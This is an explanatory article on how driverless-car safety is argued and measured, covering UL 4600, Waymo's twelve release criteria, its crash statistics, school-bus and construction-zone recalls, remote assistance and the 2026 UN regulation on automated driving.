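Developers cannot list the unknown scenarios, so they have to look for them with long road tests, varied simulations and monitoring of cars in service. If a car dangerously mishandles a situation that it meets once in ten million miles, a road test of one million miles has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A fleet driving five million miles a week would meet the same situation every two weeks on average. Monitoring in service can therefore find hazards that testing misses, but by then passengers and pedestrians are already exposed to them.

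### What a safety case has to cover

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. Koopman led the drafting. The developer states a top claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular technology, but the developer is expected to justify its choices and have an independent assessor review the argument.

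The argument has to cover machine learning, maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of people in and around the car, as well as driving. Drivers used to do much of this work without anyone specifying it. They noticed a soft tyre, told passengers to fasten their seat belts and got help after a crash. UL 4600 contains long lists of such matters, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The lists help developers avoid overlooking functions, a problem that makers of pilotless aircraft also face, but they include only what the drafters thought of.

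Two newer ISO documents address parts of the argument. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a whole automated driving system. A draft of it called for developers to set an explicit acceptance criterion for each known source of harm. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components and the data used to train them, much as learning assurance does in aviation.

### Waymo's top claim

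Waymo's top claim is that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, describe how the company divides this claim among three layers of hazards:

- **Architectural hazards** come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- **Behavioural hazards** come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
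- **In-service operational hazards** come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

The layers overlap, since a blind spot can also make a car pass too close to a cyclist. Favarò and her co-authors, who work for Waymo, find the division useful for assigning work to teams. The division also brings the car's surroundings into the argument, which an analysis of component failures would largely leave out.

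Whether a risk is unreasonable is a social judgement, so Waymo needs measurable criteria to assess it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses before it releases new software.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether hazard analyses are complete and their safety measures work |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
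| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its requirements, and the risk from any it has not yet met |
| Collision avoidance | How the car responds when other road users create a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
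| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether teams resolve remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | New hazards seen in service, and whether to suspend operations |

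For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. This model resembles the competent and careful driver in UN Regulation 157. Waymo compares the predicted crash rate with a weaker benchmark based on actual human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving.

The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo examines but not how good the results must be.

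### From criteria to a release

The specialist in charge of each method reports on the new software. A committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board sets the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

The board weighs the twelve results together without a formula. One poor result does not automatically block a release, although single events have blocked releases. The board can therefore consider context that a formula would miss, but commercial pressure could also influence its decision.

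The board also decides how to introduce the software. It can exclude some weather, limit the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in a less familiar city or update a few cars first. Staff then compare performance in service with the predictions and can suspend the service if they find a serious hazard.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, organises its safety case differently. Its public framework divides the top claim into five subclaims: the trucks are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The "fail-safe" claim contains the whole argument about what a truck does after a fault, whereas Waymo spreads that argument across its layers and criteria. Aurora's structure makes it easier to find what has replaced the driver as the fallback, but neither structure shows whether the evidence is good enough.

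### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated with the standard Poisson formula for counts of rare events, taking the human figure as exact.

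| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain reductions this large. However, the intervals do not account for errors in the comparison itself. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while the human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

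Waymo also adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, though not the time of day. Its cars often travel empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. But an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injuries.

The count of serious injuries is less certain than the large reduction suggests, because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report. Three more serious crashes would double the total from three to six, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

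Outside researchers have also found a benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot gives the result as 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Nobody can therefore make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors.

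### How many miles without a death?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result. The 3/n rule, or rule of three, gives an idea of the distance required. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

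3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles

Waymo has driven slightly more than that, but one fatal crash is enough to fail the test, whoever caused it. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. One death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. A company could leave out crashes that its car did not cause, but it would then have to do the same for the human drivers in the comparison.

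The national rate is also a rough benchmark, because it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Passing the test would show only that the taxis are no worse than human drivers. To show that the taxis' death rate is at least 80% lower, Waymo would need 1.25 billion miles without a death.

Software updates are also a difficulty, as they are for drones, because the 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of the software. Even at five million miles a week, a single version would need nearly a year to cover 250 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's development process has worked so far, but the company still has to rely on its tests and safety case for the next release.

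### Recalls and investigations

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's taxis were passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct their software, though it said it had already completed the update in November.

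Most of the violations NHTSA knows of happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026 the agency began examining whether the remedy had worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

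Roadworks have been a similar problem. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis in June 2026 after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California barred the company's cars from freeways because of such incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It then announced two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a taxi's view of an officer.

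Most of these events do not appear in the crash comparison, because it excludes freeways and does not count a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes. The events are still evidence about safety, because a taxi that passes a school bus could hit a child crossing in front of it.

They also show the limits of Waymo's release process. Its twelve criteria include traffic rules, field monitoring and stranded cars, yet violations continued after a software update that was supposed to stop them. NHTSA is trying to establish whether Waymo tested the update in too few situations or misunderstood the cause.

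### What an average can hide

If automated cars prevent many ordinary crashes but cause a few that a human driver would not, the average may still look excellent. Suppose Waymo's cars had caused ten more serious injuries by dragging people along the road, as the Cruise taxi did. The total would rise from 3 to 13, and Waymo could still report a 78% reduction compared with human drivers. A human driver might not have put those ten people at risk at all.

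*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's rules both take human driving as their baseline, and that they leave unclear how developers should address harms that net accident statistics don't capture.

Waymo replies that it uses both averages and individual events. Its criteria cover the car's behaviour in particular scenarios, and it distinguishes between conflicts that the car starts and those it responds to, partly to identify risks that automation introduces. This approach is right in principle, but without the targets, an outsider cannot tell how much a good average can offset a new kind of harm.

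The reduction also varied by type of crash, which the average does not show. In Waymo's data, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48%. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so the other driver may have caused some of the remaining rear-end crashes. Some could also have happened because the taxi braked when the driver behind did not expect it.

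### Help from a distance

When a taxi encounters something unusual, it can ask a remote assistant for information or direction. Waymo says that the assistant does not steer or brake and that the car continues to do all the driving. The assistant therefore does not do a safety driver's job. If the connection is lost, the car should remain under control and wait for help.

A human assistant's answer can still affect safety. In January 2026, a taxi correctly stopped behind a school bus and requested help. The assistant mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, so the taxi drove on, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

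Waymo thus again relies on people to a limited extent, for judgement in ambiguous situations but not for constant attention or quick reactions. This avoids much of the problem Bainbridge described, because the assistant responds to a request instead of watching for a rare failure. But the assistant sees the scene only through the car's cameras and may have little time to understand it. The car also has to detect that it needs help, and it may not request help if it wrongly classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence.

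Remote assistants' errors can add up in a large fleet. If the cars drove five million miles a week and requested help once every 500 miles, assistants would answer 10,000 requests a week. An error rate of one in 1,000 would then produce ten wrong answers. These figures are invented, and most wrong answers would probably be harmless, but Waymo has to know how many would be harmful. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance, so developers have to analyse it along with the car.

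A single event can also affect many cars at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stalled at unlit traffic signals, HeadTopics reports. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars. A company that relies on remote help needs enough of it to meet peak demand.

### Who checks the argument?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Because their job is to support that claim, they may overlook or explain away results that contradict it, and the finished document can be persuasive even if its conclusion is wrong.

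Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern in their 2023 paper and say that publishing the method invites criticism. In their 2025 paper, they add that the team writing the safety case is separate from the people who develop and run the safety methods. Another reviewer inside the company looks for bias.

Waymo has also used an outside auditor, the German certification company TÜV SÜD. Waymo (2025) says the auditors examined its safety case programme and remote assistance. According to EVMagz, they checked the safety case against an industry consortium's guidance and the standard ISO 15026-2. Such an audit can show that Waymo has a sound process and follows it, but it is not an independent finding that a particular software release is safe, and the school bus violations continued after the audit.

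These safeguards reduce the risk of bias but do not remove it, because Waymo still selects the evidence and sets the targets. The strongest is publishing the crash data, since outsiders can repeat the calculation and reach a different conclusion, though they cannot do the same for the safety case. A regulator with access to the full argument could look for counterevidence and require the company to answer it.

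### The rules in late 2026

Such a review is part of a new UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted on 24 June 2026. It applies to cars that do all the driving themselves, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must:

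- have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human
- show that their simulations and other test methods are credible
- monitor and report on performance after the cars enter service
- record safety data in the car

According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this recognition. WAM expected the regulation to take effect in about a month, but an official involved told AFP in June that it would take effect in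 January 2027. The later date is more plausible, because regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take at least six months to come into force.

The American vote does not by itself change what Waymo has to do. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve an automated driving system before it goes on the road. The agency collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can require recalls. States decide where driverless cars may operate, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

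In 2021 Waymo proposed that manufacturers prepare and certify their own safety cases. Every company would have to set out its argument, but would judge for itself whether the argument was good enough. Under the UN regulation, an authority examines the evidence before the car goes on sale. American regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, as they did with the school buses.
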